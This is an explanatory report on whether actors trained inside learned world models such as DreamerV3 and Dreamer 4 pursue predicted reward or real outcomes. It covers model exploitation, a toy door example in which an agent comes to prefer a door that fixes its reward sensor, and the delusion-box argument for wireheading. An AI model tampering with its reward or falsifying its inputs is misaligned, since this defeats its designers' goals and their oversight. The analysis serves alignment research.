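# Do actors trained inside a world model seek predicted reward or real outcomes?

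## How an actor is trained inside a world model

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation of its environment, such as a frame of a video game or the joint angles of a robot, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a number, the reward. The policy is the rule that selects an action based on the information the agent has about its situation, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. Later rewards are usually discounted, so they count slightly less than earlier ones, and the discounted sum is called the return. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) uses the standard notation, which this report also uses: $s$ for a state, $a$ for an action, $r$ for a reward, $\pi$ for the policy and $\gamma$ for the discount factor.

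Many agents learn by acting in the environment itself, which takes a lot of experience. Others first learn a world model, a network that predicts how the agent's situation will change in response to its actions, and then practise inside it. These agents can need much less experience in the environment. *Introducing Dreamer* (Hafner, 2020) reported that, on 20 simulated control tasks, agents with a world model learned in under 5 million frames (28 hours of simulated time), while agents without one needed 100 million (23 days).

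Dreamer, whose first version dates from 2019, is the best-known family of agents of this kind. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto developed the third version, DreamerV3. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) ran it on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. It was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations or a hand-built curriculum. DreamerV3 remains the standard reference point, and *DiffDreamer* (2026), a paper on flying quadrotor drones, still uses it as the representative framework. It does have a successor, Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained from recorded data alone in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*.

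The actor, which is the policy network in such an agent, is trained entirely on scores from other networks and never receives one from the environment. This raises the question of whether it ends up seeking whatever the model predicts to be rewarding or the real outcome that the designers had in mind. The answer depends partly on which numbers each network receives.

### One training cycle

DreamerV3 trains a world model, an actor and a critic at the same time, in a loop. The critic is a network that estimates the total future reward expected from a given situation.

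The loop starts in the real environment, which may well be a game or a physics simulator. The actor plays, and the agent stores each observation, action and reward in a replay buffer, along with a flag for whether the episode continued. The preprint *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) lists a buffer of five million steps, from which training draws 16 sequences of 64 steps at a time. The agent reuses this data heavily, and in Minecraft it trains on 32 steps for every step it collects.

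The world model learns from these recordings. An encoder compresses each observation $x_t$ into a set of discrete codes $z_t$. A recurrent network computes a running memory $h_t$ from the previous memory, codes and action. Together, $h_t$ and $z_t$ form the latent state $s_t$, a compact vector that summarises the situation. From the latent state, a reward head predicts the reward, a continuation head predicts whether the episode continues, and a decoder reconstructs the observation. A dynamics predictor also learns to predict $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone, without using $x_t$.

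The reward head's training loss is $-\ln p_\phi(r_t \mid h_t, z_t)$, where $\phi$ are the world model's parameters and $r_t$ is the recorded reward. The loss is large when the head assigns low probability to that reward. Other terms penalize low probability on the recorded observation and continuation flag in the same way. Two more terms pull the dynamics predictor's output and the encoder's codes towards each other, so that the model can later run without observations.

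At this point, training no longer uses the environment. DreamerV3 starts from latent states in the replayed sequences, and the actor chooses an action. The recurrent network updates its memory, the dynamics predictor fills in the codes that an observation would otherwise have supplied, and the reward and continuation heads predict the reward and whether the episode continues. The actor then chooses again. One imagined rollout has fifteen such steps, which is three quarters of a second of play in Minecraft, where the agent acts 20 times a second. An experienced human needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond, so the rollout alone is far too short to guide the actor, and the critic has to estimate the rewards that come after it.

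The formula that joins the predicted rewards to the critic's estimates is the λ-return:

$$R_t^{\lambda} = r_t + \gamma c_t\Big((1-\lambda)\,v(s_{t+1}) + \lambda R_{t+1}^{\lambda}\Big), \qquad R_T^{\lambda} = v(s_T)$$

Here $R_t^{\lambda}$ is the estimated return from imagined step $t$ onwards, $r_t$ is the reward head's output at that step, and $c_t$ is the continuation head's output, close to 1 as long as the model expects the episode to go on. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.997. $v(s)$ is the critic's estimate for latent state $s$, and $T$ is the last step of the rollout. The number $\lambda$, set at 0.95, decides how far to trust the rollout: at 0 the formula would take one predicted reward and hand over to the critic at once, and at 1 it would add up all the predicted rewards and ask the critic only at the end. (Hafner and colleagues print the critic's value for the current step inside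 the bracket. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, who keep DreamerV3's actor and critic unchanged, print the value of the next state, and the arithmetic below follows them.)

Take a rollout of three steps in which the reward head puts out 0, 0 and 1, the last for crafting an iron pickaxe, say. The continuation head puts out 1 throughout, and the critic values the three states after the first at 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5. The calculation runs backwards from the end:

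$$
\begin{aligned}
R_4 &= v(s_4) = 0.5\\
R_3 &= 1 + 0.997\,(0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.5) \approx 1.499\\
R_2 &= 0 + 0.997\,(0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 1.499) \approx 1.459\\
R_1 &= 0 + 0.997\,(0.05 \times 0.6 + 0.95 \times 1.459) \approx 1.412
\end{aligned}
$$

The critic learns from these figures first. It outputs a probability distribution over returns, whose mean is $v$. Its loss is $-\ln p_\psi(R_t^{\lambda} \mid s_t)$, where $\psi$ denotes the critic's parameters, and it falls as the critic assigns more probability to the return just computed. If the critic valued the starting state at 0.7, the update pulls that estimate up towards 1.412.

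The actor's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t}\left[\operatorname{sg}\!\left(\frac{R_t^{\lambda} - v(s_t)}{\max(1, S)}\right)\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \eta\,\mathrm{H}[\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)]\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the actor's parameters and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability that the actor gives to the action it took. The numerator measures how much better the rollout turned out than the critic expected. $S$ is a running average of the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns; dividing by it shrinks large returns to a common scale, and the $\max$ leaves small ones alone. The symbol $\operatorname{sg}$, for stop-gradient, means that the training step treats the fraction as a fixed number and changes only the action probabilities. $\mathrm{H}$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, and its small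 weight $\eta$ of 0.0003 pays the actor a little for continuing to explore.

In the example, with $S$ below 1, the fraction for the first step is 1.412 − 0.7 = 0.712, and the update makes the first action more likely. If the reward head had output 0 instead of 1 at the third step, the return from the first step would be 0.515 and the fraction −0.185, so the update would make that action less likely. The calculation does not use the reward the game would have given for those three actions.

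The earlier agent in *Dream to Control* (2019) tied the actor even more closely to the world model. It calculated how a small change in each action would change the predicted return, then passed that gradient back through the model to the actor. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) compared this method with Reinforce, the estimator shown above, and found Reinforce substantially better on Atari games. DreamerV3 uses Reinforce for every task. Both methods train the actor to increase the same predicted return, but backpropagation uses the slope of the reward head's output around each latent state, whereas Reinforce uses only the values at states the rollouts visit.

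The actor then returns to the environment to collect more experience. The encoder and the recurrent network turn each real observation into a latent state, and the agent samples an action directly from the actor. At this stage, the agent doesn't search through imagined futures or use the reward head.

### Where the environment's reward enters

The environment's reward is still used in this loop, as the target for the reward head. The gradient of that loss also runs back into the encoder and the recurrent network, so the recorded rewards affect what the latent state contains. This effect seems to be small. When Hafner and colleagues blocked either the gradients from reward and value prediction or those from reconstructing observations on 14 tasks, they found that performance depended mostly on the reconstruction gradients. Later designs have replaced reconstruction with other objectives. In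 *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, for instance, Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) train the model to predict an encoding of the next observation, and leave the 15-step rollouts and the actor and critic losses unchanged.

DreamerV3's critic also trains on recorded sequences, with a weight of 0.3 against 1 for imagined ones, although short descriptions of the algorithm tend to state that actor and critic learn purely from imagined rollouts. Hafner and colleagues added this replay term for environments where rewards are hard to predict. It uses the recursion given above, but replaces the reward head's output with the recorded rewards, and the critic's own estimate with the return imagined from each recorded state. The critic's target on replayed data therefore combines real rewards for the steps the agent took with imagined rewards for what the current actor would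 do next. The documentation of a public reimplementation, PyTorch's *DreamerV3ValueLoss*, describes the same construction, in which each replayed state's target starts with the reward recorded at the next step and ends with an imagined return. The companion guide, PyTorch's *DreamerV3 in a nutshell*, adds that this loss can also shape the latent state.

The actor has no corresponding term. Morihira and colleagues note that the critic trains on both imagined and replayed trajectories, while the actor trains only on imagined ones. Recorded rewards therefore affect the actor only indirectly, through the world model and the critic.

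Recorded rewards can still influence the actor strongly when they reach it indirectly, through the critic. With $\gamma$ at 0.997 and $\lambda$ at 0.95, the critic's estimates enter a 15-step return with weights that add up to about 0.97, nearly half of it on the estimate for the final state, and each estimate covers a horizon of about 333 steps. If a Minecraft agent is ten seconds away from its next milestone, every predicted reward inside the rollout should be close to zero, so the return comes almost entirely from the critic's estimates. Recorded rewards partly shape those estimates and can correct inflated ones, at least for situations like those in the buffer. But the buffer holds no reward that could correct the estimate for a latent state that appears only in imagination, which matters a good deal once the model is wrong.

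### Intended outcome, observed reward, predicted reward

So far, "reward" has referred to several quantities that can differ, as they can in the Minecraft experiments. The intended outcome is what the designers want to happen in the world, which here is that the agent gets a diamond. The observed reward is the number that the environment's reward mechanism delivers. The agent earns one point the first time in an episode that it obtains each of twelve items, from a log up to the diamond, and it loses 0.01 for each heart of health lost and regains 0.01 for each heart restored. The predicted reward is the reward head's output for a latent state.

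Observed reward can miss the intended outcome before any learning takes place. In the competition environment that Hafner and colleagues started from, breaking a block of diamond ore ended the episode. The diamond sometimes jumps into the player's inventory and sometimes has to be picked up, so many successful episodes ended before the agent could collect the diamond and receive the reward. The researchers found this by having people play the game, and they removed the early ending. A reward head that predicted reward perfectly would have reproduced the fault.

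Predicted reward can also differ from observed reward at the start of training. A reward head and critic with random starting weights may predict large rewards that no environment has ever given, and Hafner and colleagues noticed that this delayed the onset of learning. They therefore initialized the output weights of both networks to zero. Training on recorded rewards then brings predicted reward into line with observed reward where there is data. An actor may still do well on predicted rewards that differ from the environment's rewards, or on environment rewards that don't track obtaining the diamond, and both problems may occur at once.

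### What "seeks predicted reward" can mean

On the weakest reading, saying that an actor seeks predicted reward means only that training selected it for scoring highly on predicted reward. This is true by construction, since *Dream to Control* states the policy's objective as maximising expected imagined rewards, and DreamerV3's actor loss adds only a small bonus for exploring. However, the score is a predicted return that includes the critic's estimates, which are partly influenced by recorded rewards. Gradient steps also push the score up without guaranteeing that it reaches the maximum.

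On a stronger reading, the actor behaves in the real environment as if it were aiming at states that the model overrates. Suppose the reward head predicts the same reward for lapis ore, which is also blue, as for diamond. An actor that walks past diamonds to dig up lapis would fit this reading. An observer could establish this without inspecting the network's internals, provided that the model overrates a state the actor can reach. If the overrated state exists only in the model's imagined trajectories, the actor's efforts to reach it may look like incompetence.

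In the strongest sense, an actor seeks predicted reward if it represents the prediction internally and pursues it for its own sake, choosing actions because they raise it. The actor doesn't receive the reward head's output as an input, so replacing the reward head after training, with the rest of the agent unchanged, would not change the agent's behaviour. But the actor reads the same latent state as the reward head and has three layers to the head's one. It could plausibly compute whatever the head computes from that state, though the architecture doesn't determine whether it does.

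*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), a paper on trained networks that themselves carry out optimisation, uses three terms that fit these readings fairly well. The base objective is what training selects for. The behavioural objective is what the system appears to optimise, judging by what it does. The mesa-objective is what a network uses in its own internal search, if it runs one. The paper argues that high scores on the base objective do not determine the mesa-objective, and it compares this to biological evolution. Evolution selected animals for leaving descendants, but it doesn't follow that a squirrel buries nuts in order to have descendants.

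The training rule establishes that actors are selected for predicted reward, but not whether they behave as if they seek it or pursue it internally. An actor can also show the behaviour without the internal pursuit. One that digs up lapis may have learned only a habit of digging at blue specks, because doing so earned predicted reward in imagined rollouts. Testing for more than a habit would require a new kind of state that the world model overrates and that appeared in no training rollout. An actor that works out predicted reward and pursues it would have a reason to approach that state, while one with only the habit would not. Even then, the actor could be using the prediction as a clue to where diamonds are. It would show pursuit of predicted reward for its own sake only if it continued once its latent state held enough information to reveal that the prediction was wrong.

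## What imagined training teaches the actor when the model is wrong

DreamerV3's actor loss distinguishes good actions from bad ones only by how far the imagined return exceeds the critic's estimate, and learned networks produce both quantities. Suppose an action would really earn a return of $R$, and the model's errors add $e$ to that. The update then pushes the action's probability up or down in proportion to $R + e - v(s)$, and nothing in the loss separates $R$ from $e$. An action worth 0.3 that the model overrates by 0.5 gets the same push as an accurately predicted action worth 0.8. Backpropagation through the model and score-function estimates such as Reinforce both optimize this objective, and PyTorch's *DreamerV3ActorLoss* lets the user switch between them with one setting.

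### How errors reach the actor

Errors can start in the dynamics, the reward head or the critic. When the dynamics are wrong, the reward head may correctly score a state that the action would never have produced. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which trained robot policies inside a video-generating model, shows a rollout in which the imagined arm grasps an object while the real arm fails. The imagined grasp counts as a success, so an update based on it makes the failing movement more likely. *Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a robot to pull blocks out of a Jenga tower, gives the example of an imagined block that stays upright when it should topple.

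Dynamics errors also grow along a rollout, because each prediction starts from the previous one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a bound on the error in value that grows geometrically, at a rate equal to the Lipschitz constant of the learned dynamics, which is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. If that factor is 1.1, an error could quadruple over DreamerV3's 15 imagined steps. Short rollouts limit the growth, and so does a better starting point. Jiang and colleagues start some rollouts close to the states where the current policy fails, so the model doesn't have to predict the long approach first.

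The reward head can also misjudge a state that the dynamics predicted correctly. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, distinguish random errors from systematic ones. If each reward carries fresh noise that averages zero, the actor's gradient is still right on average, and the extra variance shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. A systematic error $b(s,a)$ behaves differently:

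$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde g] = \nabla_\theta J(\theta) + \nabla_\theta B(\theta), \qquad B(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, b(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $\tilde g$ is the estimated gradient, $J(\theta)$ is the true expected return of the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $B(\theta)$ is the total error that this policy accumulates. Timor and colleagues prove the result for rollouts with correct dynamics, which isolates the effect of the reward head's errors. These errors are systematic because a trained reward head always gives the same output for the same latent state, so imagining more rollouts only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong gradient.

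The formula also identifies errors that do no harm. If the reward head overrates every state by 0.1 and all episodes have the same length, then $B$ is the same for every policy and its gradient is zero. An error steers the actor only if some choices collect more of it than others. (Where episodes can end early, even a constant error matters, because an agent that survives longer collects more of it.)

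In a small synthetic environment, Timor and colleagues measured how quickly these errors shrink with data. Ten times as many samples cut the squared error of the reward predictions about ninefold, but that of the dynamics predictions by only about a fifth. Dynamics errors should therefore outlast reward errors where every step gives an informative reward. In Minecraft, the most important reward is rare. Even at the end of training, DreamerV3 obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes, so the buffer holds few examples from which the reward head can learn to predict that reward.

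The critic can go wrong even if the dynamics and the reward head are perfect. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that learn from a fixed dataset, using short imagined rollouts that start from recorded states. Some states are reachable only on the last step of such a rollout. Training uses the critic's values for these states as targets for the states before them but never updates the values themselves, so they can be any number, and their errors spread back to other states. When Sims and colleagues gave existing methods the true dynamics in place of learned ones, the methods failed on most environments. The agents appeared to seek out the last-step states because the overestimates started there.

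Those agents train their critics differently from DreamerV3, but the λ-return has a similar weakness. At the last imagined state, the critic's target is its own estimate, so it learns nothing about that state from that rollout. It can learn about the state only from a rollout that reaches it before the final step, or from recorded data that contains it. An agent that keeps collecting data can start new rollouts from any state it has visited, which extends how far its rollouts reach. With a fixed dataset, that limit moves only if the model changes.

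Errors that average zero across actions can still mislead the actor, because training selects for the highest prediction. For example, a model might overrate or underrate each of three actions by 0.3, with equal chance, when each is really worth 0.5. In seven cases out of eight, the model overrates at least one action, and the actor learns to prefer an action with a predicted value of 0.8. Averaged over all eight cases, the preferred action has a predicted value of 0.725 but a real value of 0.5. This gap widens as the number of actions grows.

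The gap between predicted and actual returns can be small. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between them on Acrobot Swingup, in which the agent swings up a two-link pendulum, probably because the imagined futures were short and the agent replanned at every step. This is a single task with an accurate model, but it shows that a policy optimised against a learned model doesn't always find large errors to exploit.

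The actor also can't raise its score by directly making the reward head predict higher rewards. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, the agent keeps its world model fixed while the actor learns, so the actor's gradients don't update the reward head. The actor can influence it only by changing which data the agent collects.

### What the actor has to go on at run time

In the real environment, the actor alone chooses a Dreamer agent's actions, using a latent state based on real observations and no search. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) describes the same arrangement for an agent that plays the Atari game Boxing. Its policy is updated on predicted experience and, during evaluation, receives a new observation at each decision.

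A planning agent such as the one in *Dream-MPC* imagines futures at every step and picks its actions by their predicted return. It uses the reward head for each decision, so an error there can immediately lead to a bad action. In a Dreamer agent, the same error has to change the actor's weights during training to affect behaviour, but the effect then persists without any further use of the reward head.

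The actor receives no predicted reward, but it could compute one from its latent state, and Dreamer 4 makes this especially easy. Its policy head and reward head are small networks that read the same output of one large transformer. Hafner and colleagues train the reward head to predict rewards up to several steps ahead from that output. To the extent that the reward head succeeds, the output must contain enough information to predict reward, though the policy head need not use it.

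An actor can even head for a state that exists only in the model. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with BorderWorld, a grid surrounded by border cells that the agent can never enter. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. Almost everywhere, the action West moves the agent one cell to the left. A neural network that has learned this pattern may predict the same result beside the border, which puts the imagined agent in a border cell. The agent has no real experience of that cell, so its estimate of the cell's value is arbitrary. If the estimate happens to be high, moving into the border looks better than going to the goal.

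The agents in that paper choose actions by their estimated values and have no separate actor, but an actor would have the same problem. Imagined rollouts that enter the border would raise the probability of West in the real cell beside the wall. At run time, the actor would then choose West whenever the agent stood in that cell, even if the destination didn't exist, because the actor never checks where an action leads.

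The agent hasn't moved, so the next real observation contradicts the forecast. The encoder uses this observation, so the new latent state describes the cell beside the wall, not the imagined cell beyond it. DreamerV3 compares its forecasts with the encoder's codes during training, but the actor doesn't receive this comparison or any other signal that something went wrong. It chooses again in much the same latent state as before, and West is still the most likely action. The agent could push against the wall for the rest of the episode.

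The recurrent memory may be different after ten failed pushes than after one, so an actor could in principle learn to give up. But the actor would have to learn this in imagined rollouts, where the next push always succeeds until the model changes.

Other contradictions do less damage. If a robot's grasp fails and the object rolls away, the next latent state represents the object in its new position, and the actor may well have learned a sensible response to that. Real observations keep the model's forecasting errors from accumulating while the agent acts, as those errors do over an imagined rollout, but they don't change the action probabilities that the errors produced in training.

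### Three doors

What the actor learns from a wrong model depends on which kind of reward is wrong. For example, an agent faces three doors. It opens one, receives a reward, and the episode ends.

| Door | Intended outcome | Observed reward | Predicted reward at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| C | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The agent starts with a set of recordings. Door A gives a reward of 0.8, and the recordings show this correctly. Door B gives a reward of 1 in one opening out of five and nothing otherwise, but the recordings include only openings that gave the reward, so the model predicts 1.0. *VLAW* (2026) describes a comparable problem in robotics, where world models become over-optimistic because successful demonstrations dominate their training data. A switch behind door C fixes the reward sensor at 1.0 and does nothing else. No recording shows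 anyone opening door C, and the model predicts 0 for it.

The actor starts imagined training with a one-third probability of opening each door. The episode has a single step, so the imagined return is the predicted reward, and an accurate critic estimates the average of the three, 0.6. The update depends on the difference between each door's predicted reward and this estimate, which is +0.2 for A, +0.4 for B and −0.6 for C. The probability of opening B therefore increases the most. As the actor opens B more often in imagination, the critic's estimate rises towards 1.0 and the difference for A falls towards −0.2. Once that difference is negative, training makes the actor less likely to open A, the door its designers would want it to open.

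In this example, the actor's choice depends entirely on which of the three columns is used as the score. The update would favour C if it used observed rewards and A if it used intended outcomes.

### When the agent keeps collecting data

DreamerV3 would soon run this actor on the real doors again. Because the model overrates B, the actor opens it nearly every time and mostly gets nothing. These failures are added to the recordings, and training on them lowers the reward head's prediction for B from 1.0 towards 0.2. DreamerV3 speeds up this correction by filling each training batch with the newest trajectories first, then adding older ones. Once the prediction for B drops below 0.8, imagined training favours A.

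The same process can correct the model's dynamics. In BorderWorld, each push against the wall produces a recording in which the agent stays where it is, and after training on these recordings, the model predicts that West does nothing there. The agent can't correct the value of the imaginary border cell this way because it can't visit the cell, but that value becomes harmless once the model stops predicting a way in. Aminmansour and colleagues accept that an agent may eventually correct its model in a world this simple, but they think it unreasonable to expect the same for every error in a complex one.

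One round of correction is rarely enough, because each change to the actor leads to states that the model predicts less well. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, notes that a fixed simulator fails most often on the states that a changed policy visits. Jiang and colleagues therefore collected data in two stages. They trained their model on 1,500 trajectories from the original policy, improved the policy in imagination, and then refined the model with 1,000 trajectories from the improved policy.

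Luo and colleagues tested how much such updates matter by comparing their system, which retrained its world model on the robot's latest attempts throughout training, with a version whose world model stayed frozen. On the Jenga task, the robot succeeded in 69.33% of trials with updates and 64.67% without. That is a difference of seven successes over 150 trials, which could easily be chance. Other measures show a clearer benefit. With updates, the robot made contact with the target block 89% of the time instead of 79%, and removed 2.6 blocks in a row on average instead of 1.9. Even with the frozen model, the robot did better than the policy that only imitated demonstrations, which succeeded in 48.67% of trials.

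In the door example, the agent now opens A and gets 0.8, as predicted. This continues until it opens C. DreamerV3 mixes 1% uniform random choice into the actor's probabilities, so each of the three doors keeps at least a 0.33% chance of being opened. The agent will therefore open C on average at least once in about 300 episodes. The sensor then delivers 1.0, and the reward head learns to predict it. Imagined training now favours C over A by 0.2, so the agent starts opening C. Each time, the sensor delivers 1.0 and confirms the prediction.

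During this process, the observed reward has risen from 0.2 to 0.8 to 1.0. The intended outcome rose from 0.2 to 0.8 and then fell to 0. The last change came from the model becoming more accurate, since it had previously underrated the observed reward behind C. The actor's preference for B was model exploitation, but its preference for C is reward tampering, and it would persist if the world model were perfect. (The delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite all of its observations, is a more extreme version of door C.)

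As with the lapis ore, this may just be a habit, which the actor could learn without representing the sensor or the reward.

Collecting data doesn't even guarantee that the agent finds the highest observed reward. The actor can settle on a door as soon as that door gives the reward the model predicts. Predictions for the other doors may remain wrong as long as they are lower than the prediction for that door. Suppose there is a fourth door, D, whose intended outcome and observed reward are both 0.9, but the recordings happen to contain only a few bad openings of D, so the model predicts 0.3. An actor that has settled on A, with C still undiscovered, has no reason to try D, although D is the best door by the designers' standards.

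DreamerV3's small entropy bonus for exploring has almost no effect here. In a one-step choice with rewards on this scale, the probabilities that maximise predicted reward plus the bonus are proportional to $e^{r/\eta}$, where $r$ is the predicted reward and $\eta$ is 0.0003. The gap of 0.5 between A and D would make D $e^{1667}$ times less likely than A. The agent therefore opens D only because of the uniform share, which with four doors gives D a probability of 0.25%, or an average of one opening in 400 episodes. Hafner and colleagues added this share to avoid infinite log probabilities, but it also means the agent never completely stops trying any action.

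Opening D once in 400 episodes might be enough to correct the model in a one-step task. But if reaching D took five such choices in a row, and the actor picked the right option only one time in 400 at each, it would get there in about one in ten trillion episodes. The actor tends to discover that a door is overrated because it keeps opening it, but it rarely opens an underrated door, so that error can persist. The agent's predictions may therefore look well calibrated for everything it does and still be badly wrong about what it has stopped doing.

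### When the dataset is fixed

An agent that learns only from recordings never opens door B in the real environment during training. Further training fits the same one-sided recordings more closely, so the predicted reward for B stays at 1.0 and the actor learns to open it. The mistake is discovered only when someone runs the agent in the real environment, where it earns 0.2 on average. The actor doesn't open door C only because the recordings leave it out. If they had included C, the reward head would have learned to predict 1.0 there too, and the actor would have had no reason to prefer either door.

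Dreamer 4 learns in this setting, from 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft. Half of the sequences in its data mix come from moments when a player accomplished one of the tasks. That mix contains far too much success for training the dynamics model, so Hafner and colleagues trained it only on uniformly drawn sequences, to avoid what they call "optimistic generations". Door B is an example of the error this is meant to prevent. The agent can't collect the missing failures itself, so the designers have to make sure the recordings include them.

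Dreamer 4 also penalises the actor for moving away from a frozen copy of the policy that imitates the players. This keeps the actor close to situations in the recordings, where the model has had the most data. The penalty would discourage the actor from opening a door that nobody opened. It would help less with door B, which people did open, because the recordings of it are plentiful but misleading.

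Dreamer 4 also changes which errors matter, because its actor update uses only the sign of the difference between the imagined return and the critic's estimate. A huge overestimate of the return can't dominate the update, as it otherwise might. But a slight overestimate that turns a small negative difference into a positive one now has as much effect as a large overestimate.

With these measures in place, imagined training improved real play. Dreamer 4 crafted an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. It consistently outperformed the version of the agent that had only imitated players, and its lead was larger on the harder milestones. In the situations the actor reached, the predicted rewards were therefore accurate enough that training on them improved real results. These results don't show how the actor would treat an option that the model badly overrates.

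### What the recordings leave out

New observations can correct the learned dynamics, and new rewards can correct the reward head and the critic. But the replay buffer doesn't record the intended outcome, so collecting more ordinary data won't train the reward head to predict that outcome where it differs from the observed reward.

The observations may well contain the relevant evidence. A camera could show that the room behind C is empty apart from a switch. Even if the world model learned to predict that image perfectly, the reward head would still learn to output 1.0 for it, because the sensor delivered 1.0 and the reward head is trained to match that value, even though it is wrong.

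Somebody has to change the training target. In *VLAW*, the researchers label each real attempt as a success or a failure when they reset the robot. They use these labels to retrain the model that judges success, which wasn't accurate enough without them. If a person looked behind door C and recorded a 0, that label would become the observed reward, and ordinary training would lower the prediction. People also discovered the early endings in Minecraft only by playing the game, and more training would not have revealed them.

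## The delusion-box argument and how far it reaches a trained actor

The switch behind door C falsifies only the reward, but Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, considered an agent that can falsify everything it observes. They argued that an agent built to maximise reward will use this ability. Much of the later theory of wireheading builds on their argument. But the argument concerns an ideal planner, and a Dreamer actor doesn't plan, so the conclusion applies to the actor only to the extent that the premises do.

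### An ideal planner with a box

Ring and Orseau based their agent on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an optimal learner. AIXI starts with every environment that a computer program could generate and gives shorter programs more weight. It discards the programs that contradict its observations, then picks the action with the highest expected reward under the remaining programs. No computer could run it. Ring and Orseau accept this because only an incomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy, and they wanted to know the limits of computable agents.

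The agent picks the action $a$ with the highest value $v(ha)$, where $h$ is the history of its actions and observations so far:

$$v(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v(hao), \qquad v(h) = w\,u(h) + \max_{a} v(ha)$$

Here $\rho(o \mid ha)$ is the probability the agent assigns to observing $o$ after taking action $a$. The utility $u(h)$ measures how good the history is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weight $w$ depends on how far ahead the step is. Each equation refers to the other, so the agent compares complete plans before every action. In the reinforcement-learning version, each observation includes a reward between 0 and 1, and the utility is the latest reward. The state of the world affects the utility only through what the agent observes.

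The delusion box sits between the agent and the rest of the environment. It runs a program $d$ that turns each observation $o$ into $d(o)$, which the agent receives. The agent chooses $d$ as part of its action. At first, the program leaves every observation unchanged. Ring and Orseau mean the box to stand for any way an agent might interfere with its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

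### How sure the agent must be

An agent that knew about the box would program it to output a reward of 1 at every step. A learning agent may be unsure whether there is a box at all. Let $P$ be the probability that it gives to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box earns at least $P$, because the reward is 1 if the box exists and can't be negative if it doesn't. Leaving the box alone earns at most $\bar r$ if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't:

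$$v_{\text{use}} \ge P, \qquad v_{\text{leave}} \le P\bar r + (1-P) = 1 - P(1-\bar r)$$

The agent is certain to use the box once the lower limit for using it exceeds the upper limit for leaving it alone:

$$P > 1 - P(1-\bar r) \iff P(2-\bar r) > 1 \iff P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If the agent earns 0.5 on average without the box, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 67%, and both limits equal 0.667 at that point. If it earns 0.9, the threshold rises to about 91%.

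The agent would probably switch at a lower $P$ than the derivation gives, because the derivation assumes that honest work earns a perfect reward whenever there is no box. Suppose instead that the agent expects 0.5 from working whether or not the box exists, and that a failed attempt to use the box earns nothing. It then switches when $P$ passes one half. If the agent can keep working while it sends programs to a box that may not exist, a failed attempt loses no reward, and any $P$ above zero is enough.

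Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough for $P$ to be as high as their argument needs, but they don't explain how it becomes this confident. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) grants that exploration can push $P$ arbitrarily close to 1, but notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments aren't complete proofs, despite their formal style.

### Agents with other goals

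Even an agent with no reward signal can end up using the box. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent receives a utility of 1 only once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and every step of delay halves the value. The box lets it produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success. If that series takes 3 steps and really reaching the goal takes 10, using the box is worth at least $P \times 2^{-3}$, compared with at most $2^{-10}$ for doing the task. The agent therefore uses the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, or one in 128.

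The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining probability, so the number of errors it makes before settling on a hypothesis is roughly the base-2 logarithm of how improbable that hypothesis was at the start. Suppose the agent initially gives a total probability of one in a thousand to all environments with a delusion box, and one in a billion to the true environment, which is one of them. It makes about 10 errors before it is convinced that there is a box, and about 30 before it identifies the true environment. It can avoid most of the other 20 by making the box output something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros.

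The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many environments as possible. Box output that the agent wrote itself can't help it tell apart the environments that have a box, because all of them would return the same thing. In the example, using the box could never bring the total probability of the environments not ruled out below one in a thousand, whereas watching the real environment could bring it towards one in a billion. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may try the box but won't use it consistently. They argue this for a version that already knows the true environment and expect the learning version to behave similarly.

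Even that exception depends on whether the box can generate random observations. If it can't, the agent may prefer real ones, according to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). A box with a source of noise could supply endless surprises. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes the same weakness without a box, where noise distracts an agent that seeks unlikely observations. A variant that values changes in its own beliefs avoids this because it learns nothing from pure noise.

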